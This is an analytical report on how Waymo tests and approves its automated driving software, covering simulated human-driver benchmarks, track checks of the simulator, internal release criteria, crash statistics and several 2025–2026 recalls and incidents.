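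The other 39 simulations, with the Driver as responder, were a harder test. The Driver avoided 20 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 more by braking or steering hard. It collided in four simulations, and in three others another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo (2021) reported that the Driver avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except the three rear-end crashes. But the reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, so a swerve could not lead to a second collision.

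*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares the Waymo Driver with NIEON in the 16 cases that needed an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo Driver reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The engineering society SAE International published the paper in April 2026, but the same figures appear in a 2022 version, so they describe the software of that time.

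A difference of two collisions is very little evidence. If each of those two cases had been a coin toss, the Driver would have had a one in four chance of doing better in both. The injury estimates are more persuasive, because the Driver had the lower risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the path of another, so this is mostly evidence about one kind of crash. The Driver did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six cases, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

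Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the simulator, the software and the benchmark. An outside group would need access to all three to repeat the result.

### Checking the simulator on the track

All these comparisons depend on the simulated Waymo Driver behaving like the real one. Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. A trained driver sits behind the wheel, but the car stays in automated mode even if it is about to hit something, so the tests need soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins.

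The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment in most runs. A simulated car that is further ahead has generally braked less, so both conditions favour a simulator that underestimates the Driver's safety, which is better in a safety test than overestimating it.

Kusano and colleagues say that the simulator gives a conservative estimate, but they don't report how often its results matched those of the track tests. The first condition compares only the total number of collisions. A simulator that predicted ten collisions when the track tests produced eight would meet this condition, even if it predicted them in the wrong scenes. A scene-by-scene tally would expose such errors, and Waymo must already have the data for one.

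The check also leaves out much of what CAT covers. Its 70 scenarios are about 0.5% of the San Francisco and Phoenix set. The check cannot include conflicts with vehicles, which make up 52% of that set, or the fully synthetic scenarios that engineers created because a track test would be too dangerous or impractical. The evidence for the simulator is therefore strongest for low-speed conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, and much weaker for high-speed conflicts between vehicles.

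### Scenarios missing from the library

Waymo tested the library's coverage against 419 collisions from simulations of what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. The Waymo Driver was in the responder role in all of them. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of the collisions (25%), so engineers added new ones. Of those 106 collisions, 46 involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways.

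Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library already covered most conflicts and that road testing is needed to find the rest. Both points are fair, but one in four scenarios is a lot to miss after about six years of work on CAT. They also argue that the process converges on a representative set. To support that, Waymo would need to show that the proportion of missing scenarios falls from one city to the next, but the paper gives only this one figure.

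### The speed NIEON inherits

In one of the Chandler simulations, NIEON had a higher risk of serious injury than the human driver in the original crash. The human was driving just below the speed limit when another car turned across his path. NIEON starts from the Waymo Driver's speed and position, and the Waymo Driver approached at the limit.

Scanlon and colleagues designed NIEON this way to separate two skills. Conflict avoidance is what a driver does to prevent a conflict, such as slowing near a blocked view, and collision avoidance is the emergency response once a conflict has begun. NIEON measures only collision avoidance, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have slowed down sooner, even though conflict avoidance alone prevented more of the Chandler crashes than emergency manoeuvres did.

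This limit became important on January 23, 2026, when an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

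Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model. The post did not give the model's response time or the distance at which she became visible.

NIEON's published braking figures allow a rough calculation of how much the inherited speed matters. If the modelled human took one second to respond, and the car slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph before hitting the girl, she must have appeared about 9.7 metres ahead. The table varies only the approach speed and assumes that she would still have been in the car's path.

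| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph, the speed limit | 25 mph, with no time to brake |
| 17 mph, the Waymo car's speed | 14 mph |
| 15 mph, the limit in the adjacent zone | About 7 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact; the car stops about 2 metres short |

At 15 mph, the calculated impact speed ranges from about 5 to 8 mph for response times between 0.75 and 1.25 seconds. So an attentive human driving 2 mph slower than the Waymo car would have hit her at about the same speed as it did, and one driving at 12 mph would not have hit her at all. A human driving at the legal limit would have hit her at a much higher speed. Waymo's claim may well be correct for a human who was already driving at 17 mph, but NIEON does not test whether a careful human would have been driving that fast.

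Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child appearing between vehicles during school drop-off is foreseeable, and that the right comparison is with a competent driver who adjusts to that risk beforehand. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he added that such a driver might have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the child was doing before she emerged.

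NHTSA is also investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the conditions. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation five days after the crash, notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a finding.

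### ReD

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a new model of a human driver that it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Waymo says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids a conflict, as well as how the driver responds to one. ReD also doesn't need start and end points marked by hand, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios automatically.

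The research behind it is by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The modelled driver repeats a cycle:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. Growth below a certain rate goes unnoticed.
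2. It imagines many paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the vehicle starts breaking them.
3. It adds up surprise as its current plan looks worse. Once the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the best balance of avoiding a crash, keeping a safe margin, staying in lane, holding its preferred speed, and not braking or steering too hard.

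NIEON is assigned whichever of three manoeuvres proves best in hindsight, whereas ReD has to choose while the other driver's intentions are unclear, so it can fail as people do. In one driving-simulator experiment, an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane at an angle that left no obvious escape, and most participants crashed. ReD crashed in 82.3% of its runs, and in 51.6% when Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many plans.

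This makes ReD more realistic, but it could make some tests easier to pass. An automated driver that crashed in 70% of those runs would beat the model. If Waymo adopts ReD for CAT's pass rule, it will have to decide how much human weakness the benchmark should include.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. All three conflicts involve other vehicles, and none resembles a child stepping out between cars. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier model from Waymo's researchers of how drivers manage uncertainty, including blocked views, and ReD builds on it.

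In principle, Waymo could let ReD drive the whole approach along 24th Street and see whether it slows down before the girl appears. Waymo does not appear to have published such a test. The result would depend heavily on the preferred speed set for ReD, which in the car-braking-ahead tests was the car's starting speed. To set that speed for a school street at drop-off time, Waymo would need data on how fast careful people drive there.

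## How simulated results enter the decision to deploy

Before Waymo lets a new version of the Driver operate without a human, it must judge that there is an absence of unreasonable risk. The risk that remains must be acceptably low, though not zero. Industry standards and American law define safety in much the same way, but the definition doesn't settle how low is acceptable, or how a company can know before its cars have driven the miles. Waymo's argument that it can know rests on five premises:

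1. The tests cover the conditions that the cars will meet in service.
2. Outcomes in simulation predict outcomes on the road.
3. The human benchmarks are fair.
4. Several imperfect methods, used together, reveal the risk that remains.
5. If a prediction is wrong anyway, a gradual release limits the harm.

No single test can support this argument alone, because of missing scenarios, unrealistic simulated traffic and the speed that NIEON inherits. The argument therefore depends heavily on how Waymo combines its tests and how it releases the software.

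### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release. The journal version (Favarò, 2026) has the same twelve.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews | Stated use of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | None |
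| Cybersecurity | Possible attacks and the damage they could do | None |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its check | None |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others cause | Central |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Central |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Not specified |
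| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Simulated deployment or road monitoring |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Through the other criteria |
| High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios likely to cause serious injury | Predicted outcomes |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result | Source of some bugs |
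| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Source of some expectations |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service | None |

Of the criteria for deployment, predicted collision risk probably depends the most on simulation. Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new release will have at each level of severity, then compares these estimates with adjusted human crash rates. The estimates combine real collisions with counterfactual simulations and near misses, from both test driving and earlier service. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the difference between the Driver and the human benchmark. They also check whether the release improves on its predecessors in ways that match the engineers' changes, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounters.

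The Phoenix data that Schwall and colleagues published in 2020 show how much such an estimate can depend on the simulator. The 18 actual contacts in about 6.2 million miles give a rate of 2.9 per million miles, and adding the 29 simulated contacts raises it to 7.6. If the modelled humans had avoided half of those simulated contacts, the rate would be about 5.3. Including the simulated contacts is still clearly the more cautious choice.

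Some of the evidence comes from earlier software releases that remain "behaviorally relevant", as Favarò and colleagues put it, so engineers have to judge which miles from those releases still apply to the new one.

Under the high-severity criterion, engineers assess whether the tests cover enough by tracking how often they discover new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate would be good evidence that the scenario library is approaching completeness, but Waymo does not appear to have published the rate.

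### Who approves a release, and on what terms

Each method's owner writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which should stop anyone from relaxing a target after a disappointing result.

The board attaches conditions to its approval. It can keep a new capability, such as driving in denser fog, out of the approved domain. It can also send the software to part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and decide how many of those miles each city gets. For example, two cities may have the same rule about rain but different mileage limits because the weather is much more uncertain in one of them.

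The mileage cap limits the total harm from a bad prediction. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious injuries per million miles and the true rate is 0.05. Expected injuries would then exceed the prediction by 0.3 over 10 million miles and by six over 200 million. The cap doesn't make the car any safer, so a pedestrian faces the same risk from each passing car no matter how far the fleet drives.

A gradual release also gives Waymo a chance to notice that a prediction was wrong. If Waymo expects 1.28 crashes per million miles and the true rate is double that, the first million miles will produce two crashes or fewer about 53% of the time (treating crashes as independent), so the release would often look fine. After ten million miles, the doubled rate would produce about 26 crashes instead of 13, which is hard to miss. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it can correct a bad prediction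 about ordinary crashes within weeks, but it can't do the same for deaths.

### Withheld targets and internal review

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They say that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and they point to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. The need for agreement explains why the industry has no common threshold, but not why Waymo can't publish its own targets. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo's standard for approval is strict or lenient.

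Waymo also combines the criteria by judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom blocks a deployment, although single events have done so in the past. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one number. This seems right, and an invented formula would probably be worse. But when a release does well on predicted collisions and badly on traffic rules, the decision depends on what the board members find important, and Waymo has published no record of how they settled such cases.

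The owners, the committee and the board are all internal to Waymo. As a safeguard, a separate team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, the documented argument that the approval process works. These experts did not develop or run the methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These checks should catch weak reasoning, but they offer less protection if the reviewers also want to launch.

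### Why a lower average risk does not settle safety

The fullest objection to relying on averages comes from Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The average improves in both cases, but the cars in the first example have moved risk onto a vulnerable group, and those in the second kill through conduct that we would call negligent in a human driver.

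They also doubt that the average is easy to measure. A new robotaxi has modern safety equipment, while the average human drives an older car without it. If automatic emergency braking accounts for the whole improvement, the computer could be a worse driver than a person in the same vehicle and still beat the average. Because every car in the fleet has the same driver, a faulty update or a large power cut could also cause many crashes at once. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent, including the calculation above, would miss this.

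Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's paper and argue that Waymo need not choose between average risk and conduct in single events, because it measures both. Their list includes separate criteria for traffic rules, vulnerable road users and severe crashes, so the two sides agree on more than one might expect. They differ on whether failing a single criterion should block a release. Koopman and Widen hold that an acceptably safe car must satisfy all the requirements at the same time, whereas Waymo weighs its criteria together, so a good average could still outweigh a pattern of rule-breaking.

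### What outside standards ask of a simulator

None of Waymo's twelve criteria is specifically about the simulator's accuracy. The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving, however, addresses this separately, allowing simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible. United Nations guidelines from 2024, written to inform future regulation, take a similar approach. The manufacturer has to define the simulator's purpose and the limits within which it is valid, compare its results with physical tests, and account for the remaining uncertainty.

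Waymo compares simulated results with physical tests on a track, but a European assessor would also want to know how accurate the simulator is and in which situations. Waymo has not included those figures in its public case.

### The crash record

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that crash data from service validate the predictions the company makes before release. The best outside test of the fleet's safety is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compared Waymo crashes from mandatory federal reports with human crashes from state police databases. To make the two comparable, it included only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

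A study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Over nearly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all of these crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. The human figure comes from 222 billion miles of driving, as Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Austin was the exception, but the sample there is probably small because Waymo did not open its service to the public in the city until 2025.

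The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two other limits. Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, which lowers the injury rate but not the overall crash rate. IIHS's president says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

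Waymo's own figures point the same way. Waymo lists 111 crashes with any reported injury, where its human benchmark predicts about 645. The reduction varies a lot by type:

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 |
| Front-to-rear | 102 | 57 |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 |

Waymo chose this benchmark, but the overall reduction of 83% is close to what the IIHS found. Data on deaths are still limited. Waymo had driven a little over 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, fewer than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires even when nobody dies.

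All this is strong evidence that Waymo's process as a whole produced safe driving on city streets, but much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. Waymo also relies on track tests, test drivers, a restricted domain and close monitoring, which could have made up for a poor simulator. The simulator could also overestimate the risk of left turns and underestimate the risk of merging, so that the errors cancel out in the total. To test the simulator's accuracy, Waymo would need to publish the collision rates it predicted for a release, by type and severity, beside the rates that followed. It should already have the predictions, since predicted collision risk is one of its deployment criteria.

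### Failures in service

The recalls are more informative about individual predictions, because in each case Waymo had approved software that then did something wrong. Waymo owns the cars and usually carries out these recalls by updating their software or restricting where they drive. It did not mention simulation in the detailed reports it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, for the gate, school-bus, flood and first freeway recalls, so readers have to infer simulation's role from the description of each fault.

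Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the Driver detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. At least from then on, Waymo tolerated a known weakness while it prepared a fix, so the case is more about the decision to keep operating than about the simulator.

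The Driver has a feature that keeps it from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes identified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, about a week after Waymo had deployed the release widely.

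Carrying over evidence from old software is risky because a change to one part of the Driver can alter its behaviour elsewhere, as happened here. Waymo's tests almost certainly included a plain stopped school bus. The more likely explanation is that the tests lacked the surrounding traffic that led the Driver to treat the car as blocking someone, or that the simulated traffic failed to trigger the mistake, but the recall report doesn't show which.

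Waymo deployed a fix in November 2025 after what it told NHTSA was "successful validation". It believed the cars now did better than humans around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But most of the incidents NHTSA had counted came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the agency began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. The validation evidently missed something, but the count alone doesn't show that the fix was useless, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

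In December 2025, a large power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that too many cars did so at once. Simulating one car at one dark junction would not reveal this, because the problem came from the load on the whole service. Koopman and Widen had named power cuts as a fleet-wide hazard the year before.

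On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, which The Next Web (2026) places in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as something the Driver may do on faster roads in general. The problem was therefore how the Driver responded to the water, and better synthetic sensor data alone would not have prevented it. Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac in its World Model, but generating a flood does not guarantee that engineers have tested the right kind of flood at the right speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

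Driving into closed freeway lanes is the most worrying case because the failures kept recurring after Waymo had acted on them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the first part of the history. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on June 25.

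*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo made another update on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). California banned Waymo from freeways on November 11, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

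Waymo said that in the spring incidents the Driver failed to recognise the construction zones or gave other freeway hazards priority over them. By the summer, its tests must have included construction zones. If Waymo simulated the June fix before release, as it normally does, then either the simulated closures were too unlike the real ones or the simulated cars stayed out of lanes that real cars later entered. Either way, the tests made the fix look more effective than it was.

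Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That combination would be easy to leave out of a scenario library, though Waymo has not said whether its own library included it.

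Driving in service exposed all of these problems. In its August 2026 post, Waymo wrote that there is "no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". It said that a company can run billions of miles in simulation, but driving without a human reveals new situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".
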